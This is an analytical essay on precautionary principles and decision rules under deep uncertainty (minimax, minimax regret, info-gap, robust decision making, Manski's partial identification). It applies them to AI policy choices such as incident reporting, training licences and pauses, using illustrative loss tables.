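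The Rio version only rules out lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, so a government that postpones AI rules because they cost too much doesn't breach it. The Wingspread version is stronger because it covers lesser harms, calls for action and shifts the burden of proof.

The European Commission leaves more to political judgement. It accepts that the right response may be to fund research, warn the public or do nothing. A government that does act should examine the advantages and disadvantages of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. The measure stays in place for as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high.

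Because the three parts can vary separately, some versions can't be ranked as weaker or stronger. One government might ban products, but only on good evidence, while another requires warning labels on mere suspicion. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) similarly argues that it makes little sense to put precautionary principles on a scale of strength.

### Sunstein's dilemma

Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that weak versions of the precautionary principle are truisms and strong ones are impossible to follow. Under a weak version, a government doesn't need to be certain of a harm before acting against it. No sensible government demands that certainty, just as people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. A strong version, as he defines it, requires governments to regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high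 the cost. But regulation also creates possible risks, so the principle forbids the same regulation it requires.

His examples show how common this is. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Long trials protect patients from dangerous new drugs but deprive them of good ones. In 2001 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost of removing arsenic from drinking water had forced some water companies to close, after which people dug wells with even worse water.

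Sunstein thinks strong versions of the precautionary principle seem to offer guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. This is easy to do with AI. Supporters and opponents of a licence can both say they are being cautious, because supporters may think only of the disaster it could prevent and opponents only of the medicines that slower research would delay.

Calling the weak versions truisms understates their usefulness. Sunstein himself cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem. Steel adds that a government that takes the weak principle seriously can't rely on methods that require probabilities, such as ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

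A weak version of the principle still can't settle a dispute over whether there is any evidence of danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the precautionary principle that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. It quotes the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that attacked California's SB 1047 and dismissed the threats behind the bill as nightmares with "no basis in reality". The group was denying that the knowledge condition had been met at all, so telling it that certainty is unnecessary would not answer its objection. Even if states do have a duty to regulate, that duty doesn't determine whether they should choose audits, licences or something else.

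Defenders of stronger versions reply that Sunstein attacks a principle hardly anyone holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Steel adds historical evidence that governments often responded far too late to hazards such as asbestos. When he examined supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that many had involved no regulation at all, and that most of the rules in the other cases were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin.

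That is fairly good evidence that governments tend to wait too long when an influential group profits now and the harm is uncertain or distant, conditions that describe AI quite well. But it doesn't show that governments would have picked rules that worked if they had acted sooner.

Requiring a minimum amount of evidence doesn't fully resolve the dilemma either. Steel points out that the principle still recommends both for and against a precaution if the evidence of the precaution's own dangers meets the same minimum. This is a problem for AI policy because people fear catastrophes both from AI and from restricting it. For example, a country that restricts its developers might lose its lead to one that takes fewer safety measures.

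A more technical objection comes from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who argued in 2006 that any precise version of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. For example, someone who always picks the option least likely to end in catastrophe has to give up a cure for cancer to avoid an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster. Critics replied that his proof assumes people can compare the likelihoods of all the outcomes, which they often can't when they appeal to precaution. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, weakens that reply by generalising Peterson's assumptions. However, the objection applies only to exact decision rules, so it doesn't affect the Rio version.

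### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006. It applies only under four conditions:

1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

In such cases, Gardiner recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. His everyday example is buying insurance.

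A possible AI catastrophe meets the third condition, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk are guesses is a good reason to think it meets the first. Whether it meets the fourth is disputed. Hopster, who defends a precautionary principle for climate policy, writes that all scholars of the subject seem to agree that a threat must be realistic to justify precaution; they disagree about how realistic it must be.

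A reporting duty meets the second condition more easily than a licence does, since developers can report incidents and still release their models. But Steel reads Gardiner as requiring that the precaution be certain to prevent the catastrophe. A reporting duty cannot guarantee that, and neither can a licence, since inspectors might miss a dangerous model or someone might train one abroad.

Steel also objects that nearly every decision rule recommends a precaution that has almost no downside and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. Gardiner's principle therefore avoids contradiction only by being limited to easy cases, so Sunstein's complaint about triviality applies again.

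### Steel's proportionality

Steel's own solution is *proportionality*, which he divides into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a remedy must not also count against it. For example, if no version can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, nobody can justify that war as a precaution. *Efficiency* means that the government should prefer the less costly of the remedies that pass this test.

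To apply the principle, a government first chooses a safety target and treats missing it as the harm. It then picks the least demanding knowledge condition under which the principle doesn't contradict itself. Suppose the target is to keep AI from causing mass deaths, and any scientifically plausible route to that harm justifies action. A duty to report incidents in confidence would probably pass, because it is hard to think of a plausible way it could kill many people.

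A licence might leave only a few companies making advanced models, and a single flaw could then affect hospitals and power grids everywhere at once. If that could plausibly cause mass deaths, the precautionary principle counts both for and against the licence. The government would then have to ask for stronger evidence, such as experiments. Trials of how much models help with biological weapons could meet that standard, but evidence for the danger of having so few companies probably couldn't, so the principle would support the licence.

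Consistency therefore gives a definite answer to Sunstein, but the answer depends on how a government grades two different kinds of evidence. Efficiency also can't be judged on cost alone. Reporting costs less than licensing, so a government that considered only cost would always choose reporting, even if reporting did nothing to meet the safety target. To use Steel's test properly, the government needs some idea of whether each remedy works.

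### The ruin argument

In 2014 the former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four colleagues defended a strong precautionary principle for a small class of threats. They distinguished local damage, from which people can recover, from *ruin*, which is total and permanent. They thought genetically modified crops could cause ruin because the harm might spread through the whole ecosystem. They considered most dangers of nuclear power local, so ordinary risk management was enough.

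Their main argument is about repetition. If every new AI model had the same independent chance $p$ of causing ruin, the chance of surviving $n$ models would be

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each model has a one in a thousand chance $p$ of causing ruin, the chance of ruin within a thousand models is about 63 percent. For any $p$ above zero, that chance approaches certainty as the number of models grows. Weighing the benefits of each model separately would miss this, because each one might look worth its risk.

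The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on $p$ staying the same. If the risk started at one in a thousand and halved with each new model, the chance of ruin would never exceed about 0.2 percent, even with infinitely many models. Developers might learn to make models safer, but the danger could also grow as models become more capable, and ruin would then come sooner. Giving up AI wouldn't bring the risk of ruin to zero if AI would otherwise have helped to stop a pandemic.

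Taken literally, the ruin argument also counts against a licence that only reduces the risk. If a licence halved $p$, the chance of ruin within a thousand models would fall to about 39 percent. That is a large improvement, but ruin would still be certain in the long run, so a strict follower of Taleb would have to demand a ban or rules that keep reducing the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of thinking about AI. In their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, they argue against Taleb's principle and urge policymakers not to act on speculative estimates of future risk, as Casper and colleagues note. In the essay on extinction forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make society more fragile by reducing competition and creating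 single points of failure.

This is a good objection to treating a licence as the obviously safe choice, since it is in effect a claim that licensing fails Steel's consistency test. But their claim about fragility has no better evidence behind it than many of the dangers they consider speculative. The objection also has little force against incident reporting. Narayanan was one of the 17 researchers who called for a reporting system in 2024.

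### Two proposals under each version

The next table applies the versions of the principle to a duty to report AI incidents and to a licence that developers would need before training a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models of its time.

| Version | Incident reporting | Licence to train |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | Doubt about the danger is no reason to delay it, if it is cost-effective | The same, but cost-effectiveness is harder to show |
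| Wingspread | Acceptable, but leaves the burden of proof on the public | A close fit, because the developer has to make the case for safety |
| European Commission | A proportionate early step | Justified if milder measures can't provide the chosen level of protection |
| Prohibitory | Not enough | Only if the developer first shows that there is no appreciable risk |
| Gardiner | Does not apply, because reporting can't guarantee safety | Does not apply, and the licence may also sacrifice large benefits |
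| Steel | Consistent, but may miss the safety target | Depends on the evidence about the licence's own dangers |
| Ruin argument | Not enough | Not enough unless the risk keeps falling |

None of the versions counts against incident reporting. They disagree about whether it is enough and, much more sharply, about the licence.

Sachs makes the best case for licensing in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He argues that a strong principle needn't eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. Its main benefit is that companies have to research the dangers of their products before anybody is hurt. If the public has to prove the danger, a company may prefer not to find out. In the EU, companies already have to demonstrate the safety of medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. The European Commission says this can't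 be the rule for all products.

A licence to train a model differs from these because the model doesn't exist yet when the developer applies. A drug company can test its drug before asking for permission to sell it, but the developer can show only that it has good security, a plan for testing and perhaps safe earlier models. Under the prohibitory version that would hardly ever be enough, so the licence would amount to a ban. A regulator that wanted evidence about the model itself would do better to license its release, although a thief or a careless employee could do damage before then.

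### When the remedy is in doubt

Most of the debate about precaution is about how uncertain the harm is. A government choosing AI rules is also unsure whether the remedy will work, and accepting weaker evidence of danger doesn't make an untested audit or licence more likely to work. Sunstein recommends matching the response to the strength of the evidence of harm: more research if it is weak, disclosure if it is somewhat stronger, and regulatory controls if it is stronger still. This is sensible, but a government could follow it fully and still adopt controls that have no effect.

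The Rio Declaration protects only "cost-effective" measures from delay, a condition people often overlook when they quote it. A measure that doesn't work can't be cost-effective. The European Commission likewise includes the efficacy of the options among the things a government may have to examine. Some versions of the principle have no such limit. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses one, by Aven, that requires cautious choices whether or not they are cost-effective.

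In 1997, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a case in which the remedy might fail. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment will work, others that the lake will recover by itself, and others that it will die regardless. If the last group is right, treating the lake leads to the worst result, a dead lake and sick animals. Hansson concludes that the precautionary choice is to leave the lake alone. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer a rule based on regret, which favours the treatment.

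Hansson's reasoning is too broad, because it would rule out nearly any precaution that has a downside and isn't certain to work. Suppose an unknown snake has bitten someone, and the only antidote is untested and causes headaches. The worst outcome is taking the antidote and dying anyway, with a headache as well, so by the same reasoning the patient should refuse it. An AI rule isn't reckless just because it might waste money.

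False assurance is a more serious worry because it can make the catastrophe itself more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent without a licence and 1 percent with a licence that works. If the licence doesn't work, developers drop some of their own checks and customers trust the models more, which raises the chance to 3 percent. The licence then lowers the overall risk only if it has a better than even chance of working. If a useless licence would raise the risk only to 2.2 percent, a chance of just over one in six is enough. A government therefore needs to know how people would behave if they believed in the licence, as well as whether it works.

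Under the Wingspread version, whoever proposes a risky activity has to show that it is safe. If a licence could increase the danger, the government proposing it would seem to have the same burden and usually couldn't meet it. A strict burden of proof applied to both sides again forbids both the model and the rule.

The economist Alan Randall is more willing to accept remedies of doubtful value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a remedy should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat and which responses work. The more likely it is to produce such evidence, the less proof of danger a government needs before trying it, even if it has concerns about the remedy's effectiveness. A reporting duty could qualify if officials analysed the reports. A licence could too, but only if the regulator recorded what it checked and followed up the models it approved.

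Incident reporting can also give false assurance, since an empty register may look like proof of safety when developers are failing to notice incidents. The risk is probably greater with a licence, because people easily mistake official approval for a guarantee. A legislature could reduce that risk by making clear that a licence is no defence in court. Developers would then still have a reason to look for dangers that the regulator had missed.

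## Decision rules for when probabilities are unknown

A government choosing an AI policy may not know how dangerous AI is or whether the policy would work, and its experts may disagree about both. Decision theorists have proposed several formal rules for choosing without agreed probabilities. These rules can lead to different policies on the same facts, so their assumptions matter.

### One table of losses

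Suppose a government can wait, require developers to report incidents, or require licenses for their models. The table shows the total loss to society, counting both the harm from AI and the cost of the rules. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Mild risk | Serious risk, rules work | Serious risk, rules fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reporting duties | 5 | 60 | 105 |
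| Licensing | 30 | 35 | 130 |

If the risk is mild, society loses only the cost of the rules. If it is serious and the government waits, society loses 100. Reporting duties prevent 45 of that if they work, and a licence prevents 95 if it works. If the rules fail, society loses the full 100 plus the cost of the rules.

Write $L(a,s)$ for the loss from policy $a$ in state $s$. Under *minimax loss*, which the statistician Abraham Wald defended in 1950, the government picks the policy whose worst loss is smallest:

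$$\min_a \max_s L(a,s)$$

A government that chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss would wait, because the worst losses are 100 for waiting, 105 for reporting and 130 for licensing. This rule is the maximin that Gardiner recommends for some precautionary decisions, stated in losses instead of gains.

*Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, uses *regret*, the gap between the result of the option chosen and that of the best option for the state of the world that occurred. The government picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

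$$\min_a \max_s \left[L(a,s) - \min_b L(b,s)\right]$$

| Policy | Mild risk | Rules work | Rules fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Reporting duties | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Licensing | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Reporting duties win because they are never far from the best policy, although they aren't the best policy in any of the three states.

*Expected loss* requires probabilities. The government multiplies each loss by the probability of that state and adds the results. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the expected loss is 80 for waiting, 53.5 for reporting and 43.5 for licensing, so the government chooses licensing, and each of the three respectable rules considered so far leads to a different policy.

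The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between optimism and pessimism, the *Hurwicz rule*, which gives a weight $\alpha$ to a policy's worst loss and $1-\alpha$ to its smallest loss. Waiting scores $100\alpha$, reporting $5 + 100\alpha$, and licensing $30 + 100\alpha$. Waiting has the lowest score whatever the weight, because the rule uses only each policy's best and worst results. Here those occur when the risk is mild and when regulation fails, so the rule leaves out the one state in which regulation does any good.

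Minimax loss favours waiting only because the rules might fail. Without the third column, the worst losses would be 100, 60 and 35, and minimax loss would favour licensing. As in Hansson's reasoning about the dying lake, applying minimax loss strictly would mean rejecting almost every rule that costs anything and might fail, even if the government were 99 percent sure it would work.

Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, quotes Savage as calling the minimax rule "ultra-pessimistic" and complaining that in some cases no amount of experimentation would change its recommendation. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a version of this for a class of problems in which data can't fully settle which treatment is better. In those problems, the rule keeps the status quo whatever the data show.

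The table also shows that the parties can agree on a policy without agreeing on how likely the risk is to be serious or the rules are to work. Compared with waiting, reporting adds a loss of 5 in every state and prevents a loss of 45 if the risk is serious and the rules work. Licensing adds 30 and prevents 95. Let $q$ be the probability that the risk is serious and the rules work. Waiting has the lowest expected loss if $q$ is below 1/9, reporting if it is between 1/9 and 1/2, and licensing if it is above 1/2. One adviser might think the risk is 90 percent likely to be serious and the rules 30 percent likely to work if it is. Another might say 40 percent and 70 percent. Their values of $q$ are 0.27 and 0.28, so both should support reporting duties.

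### When a rejected option changes the choice

Now suppose someone proposes a moratorium on training advanced models. Its loss is 60 if the risk is mild. If the risk is serious, its loss is 10 if the moratorium works and 160 if it fails. The policies' largest regrets are then 90 for waiting, 50 for reporting, 30 for licensing and 60 for the moratorium. Minimax regret now recommends licensing instead of reporting, even though the losses from the other policies haven't changed.

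The choice changed because adding the moratorium lowers the best available loss from 35 to 10 when the rules work, so the regret from reporting rises from 25 to 50. Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that a sensible rule shouldn't let a new option reverse the choice between two existing ones. For example, someone who prefers fish to chicken shouldn't switch to chicken after learning that beef is also available.

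Changing a choice when an option is added can be reasonable if the new option carries information. A diner might switch dishes if the beef suggested that the kitchen was better with meat. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* describes research on animals whose apparently irrational choices may make sense for this reason. But in the example, adding the moratorium gives no information about AI, so this reason for switching doesn't apply.

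A better defence is that regret measures missed opportunities, and a new option creates new ones. If a government could have adopted a moratorium that cut the loss to 10, its critics could fairly say that choosing reporting duties instead made the loss 50 higher. Someone who cares about that comparison should expect the answer to depend on which policies were available.

Under minimax regret, the choice between two policies can depend on which other options are listed. This is reasonable for a planner with a fixed list, but legislators can add to it. To make reporting look inadequate, a supporter of licensing could propose an extreme moratorium that has no chance of passing. Analysts can guard against this by leaving out options that nobody could adopt and by stating whether the recommendation changes when they remove any one rejected option. If it does, minimax regret alone is a poor reason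 for the choice.

Adding the moratorium can't change how minimax loss or expected loss ranks the original three policies. But with the probabilities used above, the moratorium has the lowest expected loss, at 35, so whether a government should consider it is still an important question.

### Choosing with a set of probabilities

A government might have some idea of the probabilities but be unable to settle on one set. Suppose one expert accepts the probabilities above (0.2, 0.7 and 0.1), while a sceptic says 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The government takes both views seriously, along with every mixture of the two.

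| Policy | Expected loss, first expert | Expected loss, sceptic | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Reporting duties | 53.5 | 36 | 53.5 |
| Licensing | 43.5 | 51 | 51 |

A policy is *E-admissible* if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one set of probabilities that the government takes seriously. Licensing passes because it is best under the first expert's probabilities, and reporting because it is best under the sceptic's. Waiting fails because neither expert, nor any mixture of their probabilities, puts $q$ below 1/9. The government then has to choose between licensing and reporting on other grounds, such as fairness.

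Under *gamma-maximin*, the government always picks the policy whose worst expected loss across the whole set of probability distributions is smallest, which here is licensing, at 51. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that both rules agree with ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one distribution. If it contains every possible distribution, gamma-maximin becomes minimax loss.

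Gamma-maximin can change its recommendation for reasons that should not matter. Suppose the sceptic moves five percentage points of probability from the outcome where risk is mild to the one where risk is serious and the rules fail. The sceptic's $q$ is still 0.2, so the sceptic still prefers reporting to licensing by the same margin. But the sceptic's expected loss from licensing rises to 56, and gamma-maximin now recommends reporting.

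Rules that use sets of probabilities can also go wrong when decisions come one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives an example based on an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias can take two bets, one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. If they judge each bet by its worst expected result, they will refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5.

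Elga concluded that beliefs should be precise probabilities because he thought no rule for imprecise ones could forbid refusing both bets. Others pointed out that some rules do forbid it, and Elga conceded this. A legislature that votes on bills separately can similarly reject two bills that are worth passing together. For example, a reporting duty and a regulator to read the reports might each be useless without the other, so the legislature should consider them together.

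A government also can't avoid the problem by making the set of probabilities as wide as possible. If the set includes every probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis, ordinary evidence never narrows the range, because evidence can't move a starting probability of 0 or 1. The set is useful only if the government excludes some probabilities at the start.

### Robust decision making

In *robust decision making*, analysts look for a policy that does acceptably well in many possible futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present it as an alternative to describing one best-estimate future and planning for that. The procedure is roughly this:

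1. Officials, analysts and the people affected agree on goals, candidate policies and the main uncertainties. They also need a computer model of how a policy would lead to results.
2. Analysts run each policy through the model in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They redesign the policy to cope better with those conditions, often by adding warning signs to watch for and further steps to take if the signs appear.
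5. They test the new version in the same way and show officials what the extra protection would cost.

Officials need to consider probabilities mainly at the end, when they judge whether the conditions in which a plan fails are likely enough to be worth guarding against. They don't have to estimate how likely each future is.

In a 2010 paper, Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the water supply of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves an area east of Los Angeles. In their simulations, the agency's existing long-term plan could become very expensive under three conditions: a large fall in rainfall, climate change that cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaking through to the groundwater. Letting the agency adapt the plan over time removed 72 percent of the high-cost results. A version that also expanded groundwater storage and water recycling sooner,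 and added efficiency measures if shortages looked likely, removed more than 80 percent.

These percentages are shares of simulated futures, so they aren't probabilities, and they don't show that residents ended up with cheaper water. The agency gained a short list of things to monitor and a reason to start some projects early.

Dropping probabilities doesn't always change the advice. In 2018 Ryan Sriver, Lempert and colleagues used both robust decision making and a full probabilistic analysis to assess whether the Port of Los Angeles should protect its facilities against extreme sea-level rise. The two methods led to similar recommendations but gave officials different information.

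Climate researchers also combine this kind of stress test with minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) optimises policies under different assumptions about how the climate and economy work, then calculates how much each policy would lose if other assumptions were true. As the title indicates, guarding against model errors calls for faster emissions cuts. In the table, minimax loss favoured waiting, but here a cautious method favours more action. A "robust" policy can be strict or lenient, depending on what the model includes.

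### Info-gap theory

*Info-gap theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a policy became unacceptable. The government sets a maximum tolerable loss $L_c$. The robustness of a policy $a$ is the largest error $h$ at which its loss still stays within that limit:

$$\hat{h}(a) = \max\{h : \max_{u \in U(h)} L(a,u) \le L_c\}$$

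Here $U(h)$ is the set of all possibilities within distance $h$ of the estimate. The government chooses the policy with the greatest robustness.

Suppose the risk is known to be serious, and the best estimate is that reporting prevents 45 units of harm and licensing prevents 95. Let $h$ be the largest fraction of these benefits that might fail to appear. The worst-case loss is then $60 + 45h$ with reporting and $35 + 95h$ with licensing. If the government can tolerate a loss of 70, licensing is more robust, because the loss stays within that limit as long as no more than about 37 percent of the benefit fails to appear, compared with 22 percent for reporting. If it can tolerate a loss of 90, those thresholds rise to about 58 percent for licensing and 67 percent for reporting, so reporting is more robust.

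The method therefore requires a government to state what result would be good enough, which politicians often avoid doing. But the recommendation can depend on that choice as much as on the evidence. If the government set its tolerable loss at 100, for example, waiting would be completely robust, because it never loses more than that.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory since the late 2000s. He argues that its robustness calculation is a special case of Wald's minimax reasoning and examines only the area around the best estimate. Under severe uncertainty, the truth may be far from that estimate. Ben-Haim replies that the method doesn't require knowing the worst case, because it leaves open how large the error might be.

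Ben-Haim is right that this is an advantage, but Sniedovich's criticism is serious for AI. A government can learn little from an error of 58 percent if the estimated benefit of licensing was a guess. The example also assumes that both estimates could be wrong by the same fraction. If officials know much more about reporting duties than about licences, a licence that survives an error of 37 percent may be a less safe choice than a reporting duty that survives 22 percent. Info-gap theory fits better where there is a reasonable starting estimate, such as for the strength of a bridge.

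### Bounds and partial adoption

The economist Charles Manski first works out what can be learned from the data without strong assumptions. Often the data only narrow the answer to a range, a situation he calls *partial identification*. In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* (Manski 2025), he argues that some economists avoid strong assumptions by studying whichever groups a natural experiment happens to affect, and that their results have little relevance to policy. He prefers a wide but credible range for the people the policy would cover.

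Suppose a regulator knows that 60 percent of small AI developers get through a year without a serious incident. She picks 100 of them at random for a trial of outside audits. At the end of the year, 50 have had no serious incident, 20 have had one, and 30 haven't said whether they had one. The success rate with audits could be anywhere from 50 percent, if all 30 had incidents, to 80 percent, if none did, so the data can't show whether audits improve on the existing 60 percent.

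A regulator who looks only at the worst case would reject audits, because their worst result, 50 percent, is below the 60 percent without them. Under minimax regret, she compares the largest possible loss from each choice, which is 20 percentage points if she rejects audits (80 minus 60) and 10 if she adopts them (60 minus 50). If she has to treat every developer alike, she should adopt them.

She could also require audits of only some developers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives Manski's formula for the share that minimises the largest regret. If $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest possible success rates for the existing policy $A$ and the new policy $B$, the share that should get $B$ is

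$$\frac{U_B - L_A}{(U_B - L_A) + (U_A - L_B)}$$

In the example this share is $0.2/(0.2+0.1)$, or two thirds. If audits turn out excellent, the regulator loses 20 points on the unaudited third, an average of 6.7 points across all developers. If they turn out harmful, she loses 10 points on the audited two thirds, which also averages 6.7. Her largest possible regret is therefore a third lower than if she audited everyone. Manski calls this *diversification*, and it works much like an investor spreading money over several shares. Splitting the developers also creates a comparison group that the regulator can learn from later.

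Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, writes that when the better policy is unclear, the split is always best under minimax regret unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections. Fixed costs matter for AI because a government needs nearly the same expert agency to license three developers as to license six. Companies would also object, with some justification, if a lottery gave them a burden that their competitors escaped.

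The calculation also assumes that the regulator can add up the results for each developer separately. That is plausible for audits of hiring software, but it fails if people can switch between developers, because a criminal who can't get help from three licensed models can use a fourth that isn't licensed. Diversification is therefore promising for common harms at many similar companies, but much less so for a catastrophe that any one of a few developers could cause.

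### Probabilities hidden in the list of states

Bayesians, who think people should express uncertainty as probabilities, object that these methods only hide the probabilities. Somebody has to decide which states to put in the table, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

Suppose a cautious analyst adds a fourth state, in which delay makes a serious risk much harder to control. In this state, waiting loses 140, reporting 120 and licensing 50. Under minimax loss, the choice changes from waiting to reporting, because their worst losses across all four states are now 140 and 120, and licensing's is 130. Under minimax regret, the choice changes from reporting to licensing, because the largest regrets are now 90 for waiting, 70 for reporting and 30 for licensing. Both choices are the same whether the new state has a one in two chance of occurring or one in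 a million. Under expected loss, a state with a one in a million chance would hardly matter.

Someone has to judge whether a state is plausible enough to include, and that looks very much like judging its probability. A supporter of these methods granted, in a discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary, but pointed to research on how to select them more carefully.

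Minimax regret can be equivalent to assuming a particular probability. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows that, for one kind of choice between a known policy and an uncertain one, it gives the same answer as a Bayesian whose best guess is the midpoint of the range. The same holds in the audit example, where the midpoint of 50 and 80 percent is 65. That beats the existing policy's 60, so the regulator adopts audits. But using the midpoint assumes that half of the silent developers had incidents, which is too optimistic if developers with something to hide are more likely to stay silent. If more than 20 of the 30 had incidents, audits would look worse than the existing policy.

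Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. The economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg questioned whether people do or should obey the axioms. In one of Ellsberg's examples, people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities explains this preference, but many people see nothing wrong with it.

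The other reply to Bayesians is that people can make up a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Mark Kaplan accused orthodox Bayesians of "advocating false precision", because someone pressed for a probability may say 0.8 with no reason for choosing it over 0.7. The claim that licensing might fail is easier to defend than the claim that it has a 12.5 percent chance of failing.

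The Bayesian objection is correct, but it doesn't justify trusting an invented probability. A government can give both sides most of what they want by reporting break-even points. In the original table, it can report that licensing is worth choosing only if $q$ is above 1/2, then ask whether the evidence supports a value that high. This doesn't require an exact probability, and it lets people who disagree with the judgement see how it was made.

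### Deep uncertainty in AI policy

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AI, mostly to argue that governments should prepare for a range of futures. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) proposes that policymakers should be able to act early and at scale, adjust rules quickly as conditions change, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for rules on governments' own use of AI that are robust across several plausible paths for the technology up to 2030.

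*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that planning can't just follow the most likely forecast, and uses scenarios to work out what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. Scenarios in which people lose control of AI put demands on up to 12 of the paper's 13 capabilities at once. This result is useful to a planner who had assumed that different crises would need different agencies, though it depends on the scenarios chosen.

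The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorts policies by how much they depend on when very capable AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and ways to track progress are valuable whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, while strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction and review.

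This advice is sensible but largely avoids the hard choice, since two people who accept all of it could still disagree about licensing. Expertise and monitoring resemble reporting duties in the table because they have fairly small downsides in every state and help in some. Sarma and colleagues also relied on judgement to draw up their list, rather than simulating policies in thousands of futures as Lempert and Groves did.

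A simulation like theirs would need a model of how AI rules change what developers do and how much harm follows. Water planners understand rain and reservoirs reasonably well, but nobody has a comparable model of what a licence does, and running a bad model thousands of times would not correct its errors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that even established methods of risk management and safety engineering have been applied comparatively little to frontier AI. It also lists as unsolved how to make models of AI risk comprehensive with so little historical data, and how to combine evidence from tests, incident reports and other sources.

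### Testing an estimate from a single model

A recent estimate shows what can go wrong when policy advice relies on one forecasting model. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next AI model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that delaying the training run by six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland added that the forecasting model probably understated the delay in capabilities slightly.

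The estimate is so low partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six-week gap before one training run. The gap hardly matters if most progress comes from that research, but the overall delay to progress could be much closer to six weeks if progress depends mainly on large training runs.

Similar estimates from the same model don't show that its assumptions are right. For example, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland estimated that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their similarity only confirms what that model predicts.

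Changing one assumption can greatly change a forecast. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model so that AI is slower to learn which research results have real value. This moves the predicted arrival of AI able to do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a delay of 20 months. An estimate of how far a pause shifts that date may be less sensitive to such changes, because some errors affect the forecasts with and without the pause equally. But the two estimates can't be fully separated, since both depend on what drives progress.

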